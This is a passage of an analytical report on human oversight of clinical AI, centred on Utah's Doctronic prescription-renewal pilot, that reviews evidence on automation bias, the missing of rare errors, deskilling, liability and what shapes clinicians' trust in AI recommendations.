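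The Act requires human oversight proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, but not human approval of each output, so a European version of Doctronic might be able to argue for reviewing only a sample of renewals. Data protection law is stricter in principle. It gives people a right, with exceptions such as explicit consent, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine. European data protection authorities have advised that a decision still counts as solely automated if the human review is only a token step, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

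Letting reviewers override the AI is the easiest Article 14 duty to meet, since it may take only a button. Awareness of automation bias is easy to teach but may achieve little. Physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy still followed wrong advice in the trial that Sánchez describes. A hospital could therefore meet every duty in the article and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors.

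### Attention to rare errors

Rare errors are harder for reviewers to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reviewing a renewal request differs from searching an image, and physicians have more at stake than volunteers. But if a similar effect occurs in prescribing, the experiments in which a third or half of the advice was wrong overstate how well clinicians would catch a good system's errors. Improving the AI would still be worthwhile, because the total number of missed errors can fall even as reviewers get worse at finding them. In the luggage experiment, the volunteers missed a tool in 3.5% of all images when tools were common and 0.3% when they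 were rare. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers are catching many of the AI's mistakes.

Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting fake weapons into the images and recording whether staff notice. A prescribing service could do the same with invented patients, such as one whose answers describe internal bleeding while the AI recommends renewing apixaban. The share of these cases that physicians caught would be direct evidence about their oversight, which agreement rates can't provide. The Utah agreement lists approval rates, agreement rates, escalations and customer satisfaction among its benchmarks, but no test of the reviewers.

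Thorough review is also expensive. If each review took three minutes, 1,000 renewals would take 50 hours of physicians' time a day. A service that charges $4 a renewal will have trouble paying for that time, and saving it is much of the reason to automate renewals.

### Does AI erode the skill needed to oversee it?

A reviewer must also know how to do the task. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found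 an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall was statistically significant, but the study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations. The centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Nobody randomly assigned patients to examination with or without AI after its introduction, so the two groups may have differed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original rate. If the AI helps at all, this suggests something besides lost skill had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

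Skill loss matters if an AI's safety depends on a doctor noticing its mistakes, so another reply, that the AI will always be available, is not enough. Few people worry that doctors can no longer do long division, because calculators are almost never wrong or unavailable.

Prescribing may also differ from colonoscopy because clinicians can learn from the software, as they may have in the Kenyan clinics and the INSPIRE trials. In both, clinicians made their own decision before the software gave feedback on it, whereas the colonoscopy software highlighted growths while the doctor was still looking. This difference in timing may determine whether clinicians learn or lose skill, but nobody has tested that directly for prescribing.

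Doctronic's third phase would give physicians no such practice, because they would see only the difficult cases and a small sample of the routine renewals. After a few years, a new physician on the review team might never have handled routine renewals. Perhaps this loss would be small, since the physicians would still manage patients elsewhere.

### A physician in name only

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. Worse, Green argued, the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier to approve a faulty system. Utah's exchange with its licensing board partly fits this criticism, because the state answered a request for suspension by pointing to the physicians who reviewed each refill.

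But physicians in Utah did question the AI's recommendations in phase one. They asked for more information in 9% of the renewals it recommended, and two of them independently objected in 13 cases. An imperfect check that stops some dangerous renewals is better than none, as long as the state doesn't treat it as proof that the AI is safe. Human review also gives patients someone to appeal to and produces the data regulators need.

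Elsewhere in the agreement, the state promised not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a physician who had never considered it. The exemption is fair to the physician, since disciplining them would make them a "moral crumple zone", a term Elish (2019) coined for a person who takes the blame when a machine they barely control fails. But the exemption also means that the name on the prescription doesn't identify anyone who is answerable for the decision.

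Patients can still sue Doctronic because the agreement preserves their legal remedies, but this may be hard in practice. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, an August commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues still described capped damages and compulsory arbitration.

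Green proposes that institutions should have to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the planned human oversight works. Utah has some of the tools for this, including monthly reports, staged expansion and the power to end the pilot at any time. However, the agreement sets no passing score for any of its benchmarks. Officials have promised to require Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before physicians stop checking renewals in advance, but they have not specified how many serious errors would be too many.

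## What clinicians say earns their trust

Four recent interview studies asked clinicians what affects their trust in AI, using a model or a mock-up of one:

- Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate.
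- Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, six of them physicians or nurse practitioners. The staff saw a mock-up that rated the risk of treatment failing to control the virus.
- Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic. They used a working model that recommends one of four therapy programmes.
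- Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about three ways of explaining a prediction.

Only the Danish model recommended a treatment, and none recommended a drug. The interviews show what clinicians notice and object to, but they can't show whether anyone's decisions would improve.

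### When clinicians want an explanation

Clinicians often seem to want an explanation when they disagree with the AI. One participant in the HIV study would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and their own estimate was lower, but probably not if the two matched. In the Australian interviews, six of the 14 participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is, and two said that junior staff need explanations more. Others may have agreed without saying so. These accounts are consistent with the antibiotic switching experiment, where clinicians opened explanations in only 9% of cases.

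Clinicians who check a recommendation only when they disagree with it save time but miss errors they share with the AI. One Danish psychologist trusted the model more because it agreed with them, then added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The worry is justified because the developers had trained the model on the clinic's own past treatment choices, so it would tend to agree with the psychologists even where those choices were poor.

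In the same study, one explanation helped psychologists with a case they found hard to assess. The fictional patient had a fear of heights but low scores on every questionnaire. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation cited the patient's "yes" to a question about having such a phobia. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer but could immediately check it in the record.

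### What puts clinicians off

Three Australian participants warned that ambiguous factors in an explanation cause confusion. Some HIV staff struggled with a timeline that numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, and one asked how old an entry about injection drug use was. The Danish psychologists were less trusting when an explanation cited a demographic factor with no obvious relevance.

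Missing information was a more serious objection. All five psychologists wanted the model to use what patients had written in their own words, which can reveal a suicide risk or show that the clinic's treatments are unsuitable. HIV staff judge risk partly by housing, insurance and family support, most of which the mock-up left out. Explaining the prediction better would not fix this, although a list of the data the model used would let clinicians see what was missing.

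Explanations also take time to read, and seven of the Australian participants wanted them to be short and optional. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews an interview study of physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some of these prescribers skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant, while others looked at them only to confirm their first judgement.

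Rahman and colleagues found that clinicians generally tolerated conflicting explanations as long as the warning was accurate, because they would assess the patient anyway. Participants saw the same warning with explanations from two different methods. In one case, the vital sign behind the alarm was the first method's top factor but was missing from the second method's list.

That is reasonable for an alert that only prompts someone to go to the bedside. It is less reassuring for a recommended dose, which the clinician might follow without further checks. Both warnings in the study were correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of an incorrect warning.

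### What clinicians read into an explanation

The German participants compared three explanations of the same predicted deterioration: a bar chart of Shapley values, a list of changes in laboratory results that would have altered the prediction, and a rule with thresholds. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. Ten said it matched their own clinical reasoning, but seven were unsure what its values meant. Nine also commented favourably on the information the chart gave about the prediction's accuracy, although Shapley values don't measure accuracy.

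Six participants thought the list of changed laboratory results could support treatment decisions, but Haas and colleagues say this use needs careful limits. The list might show that a lower creatinine would have changed the prediction, but not whether any treatment would lower it or help the patient. One HIV clinician said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix that before the other factors. But the mock-up's explanations came from LIME, which can't predict what would happen if the clinic arranged transport. Clinicians may therefore trust an explanation partly because they think it shows the effects of an intervention when it doesn't.

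### Trust for some tasks but not others

One Australian doctor would trust the software to list which patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use". The Danish psychologists would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but some objected to letting it reject anyone.

Trust also depends on how sick the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments in Atlanta. About 75% would trust an AI's recommendations for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% for a critically ill one. This caution may be wise, because the newer sepsis model lost its advantage over doctors in patients with several failing organ systems. But the clinicians were answering a general question about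 AI, so their answers can't reflect any particular system's accuracy.

Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Ten preferred an opt-in design, in which the clinician must choose the change, and seven preferred a recommendation linked to its evidence. Several of the researchers are involved in a trial of the same tool, and each pair of mock alerts differed in more than one way. The preferences are believable, but they don't show which design would lead to better orders.

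### What the reviews found

Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies of whether explanations change clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and raised or lowered it in the other two depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. The five positive studies all relied on clinicians' self-reports, and one didn't clearly state how many clinicians took part. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten.

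One of the two studies with varied results was about chemotherapy prescriptions. Its 41 participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

Jackson and colleagues also found ten studies of how explanations affect attitudes to AI. Attitudes improved in four, worsened in three and did not change in three. A fall in trust can be a good result, and in two studies trust fell when the AI was explaining wrong advice.

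The same review reports that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes predicted whether they accepted advice. Only four of the 11 measured trust in AI directly. The others measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability or compared their reactions to advice from AI and from people. None tested whether clinicians with more favourable attitudes made better decisions.

Wrong advice lowered performance in 9 of 10 studies. The review also concludes that clinicians often can't tell right advice from wrong, but it gives no count of studies for this. Clinicians can tell them apart to some extent, since in two of the studies they agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice.

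Strong and colleagues report increased trust, confidence or willingness to use AI in 28 of the 57 studies that measured trust. Only 11 found that clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was, and ten found over-reliance, under-reliance or a loss of trust after errors. The categories overlap, but many more studies reported increased trust than trust that matched the AI's quality.

### Trust and acceptance over 21 cases

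Most of these studies measured trust or behaviour once, but the October 2026 pilot *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* measured both repeatedly. Its 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 fictional cases from one of two series. The AI's advice was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been right, and won or lost points.

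| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 84% (568 of 680) | 50% (374 of 748) |
| Rejected or unanswered | 16% (112) | 50% (374) |

Participants therefore made the right choice in 66% of cases. Accepting everything would have been right in 48%, and rejecting everything in 52%, so they had some ability to judge the advice. They also rated wrong advice 0.77 points lower on a seven-point trust scale before they learned that it was wrong, but they still accepted half of it.

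Feedback did not appear to teach participants to reject bad advice. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw (28 of 68) and 51% of the later ones. This comparison is rough because the later errors may have been harder to spot.

Trust fell by about one point over the 21 cases in one series and stayed level in the other. The series differed in their cases and the order of errors, and only one had a time limit, so the researchers can't explain why the results differed. On cases that participants found difficult, trust was lower overall and differed less between right and wrong advice. If that exploratory result holds up, clinicians are more cautious on hard cases but no better at judging the advice.

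The pilot probably exaggerates how often clinicians would accept wrong advice in practice. Nurses don't ordinarily make all of these diagnoses, and nobody verified participants' credentials. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and one physician reviewed them. But few real systems would be wrong half the time, and seeing errors that often gave participants more reason to stay alert than most clinicians have.

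### Which influences have the best evidence

This table ranks seven influences on clinicians by how well studies support their effect, best supported first. The order is a judgement, because few studies have compared the influences directly.

| Influence | Best evidence | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the work | Randomised trials of real prescribing, in which it was one part of a package | Reliance |
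| Agreement with one's own judgement | Two real deployments and several interview studies | Trust and reliance |
| Observed accuracy | Experiments, mostly outside medicine | Trust and reliance |
| Visible errors | A few experiments with mixed results | Trust |
| Stated uncertainty | Two experiments with clinicians | Perhaps calibration |
| Clinical trials | Clinicians' stated preferences | Trust, by their own account |
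| Responsibility for harm | Interviews and ethical discussion | Willingness to rely, by their own account |

Fit with clinicians' work comes first because prompts built into the ordering system changed prescribing substantially in the INSPIRE trials, although clinicians also received training and feedback. Better fit doesn't ensure well-calibrated trust. AI Consult also appeared during clinicians' normal work, but a panel thought only a minority of their responses to its red alerts were justified.

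In the Australian interviews, 12 of 14 participants linked trust to whether a recommendation agreed with their own judgement. Agreement also affects behaviour. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change. One was a randomised trial of advice on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children. Agreement is a poor basis for deciding how much to trust advice, because advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the clinician would have done.

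Eleven of the Australian participants said they would come to trust a system through repeated use and consistent performance. In the psychology experiments on advice, people gave more weight to advisers described as good, but those experiments tested the effect of reputation more than that of observed accuracy. Clinicians can use a track record to judge how much to trust a system in general, but they can't use it to identify a particular wrong recommendation unless they also learn which kinds of patient the system gets wrong.

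Strong and colleagues cite two studies in which trust fell sharply after clinicians saw the AI make errors, even though it performed within the expected range. In the pilot, errors lowered trust over time in only one series, and participants kept accepting wrong advice. Seeing errors may therefore lower clinicians' trust in a system without helping them catch later ones.

Stating the AI's uncertainty is the most promising way to calibrate clinicians' trust, because it can differ from one recommendation to the next. In one of the two experiments that Jackson and colleagues found, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but performance fell when the AI's stated certainty was high. The Danish model ran 100 times for each patient, with small random changes to its network, and displayed the spread of the results. The psychologists understood this display easily and relied on it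 more than on the explanations. But a narrow spread means only that the model's answers were similar, and they could all be wrong.

Clinicians often ask for clinical trials, as the sepsis doctors did, and nine of the Australian participants mentioned evidence or proven usefulness. None of the interview studies or surveys tested whether learning of a successful trial changes what clinicians prescribe. A successful trial would give them good reason to use a system but, like a track record, would not establish whether a particular recommendation is right.

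The evidence is weakest on how responsibility for harm affects trust. Prescribers in the HIV study linked their hesitancy to liability, and 27 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed discussed accountability, usually without testing its effect. Clinicians who expect to be blamed might check each recommendation more carefully, or they might reject more of them, including good ones.
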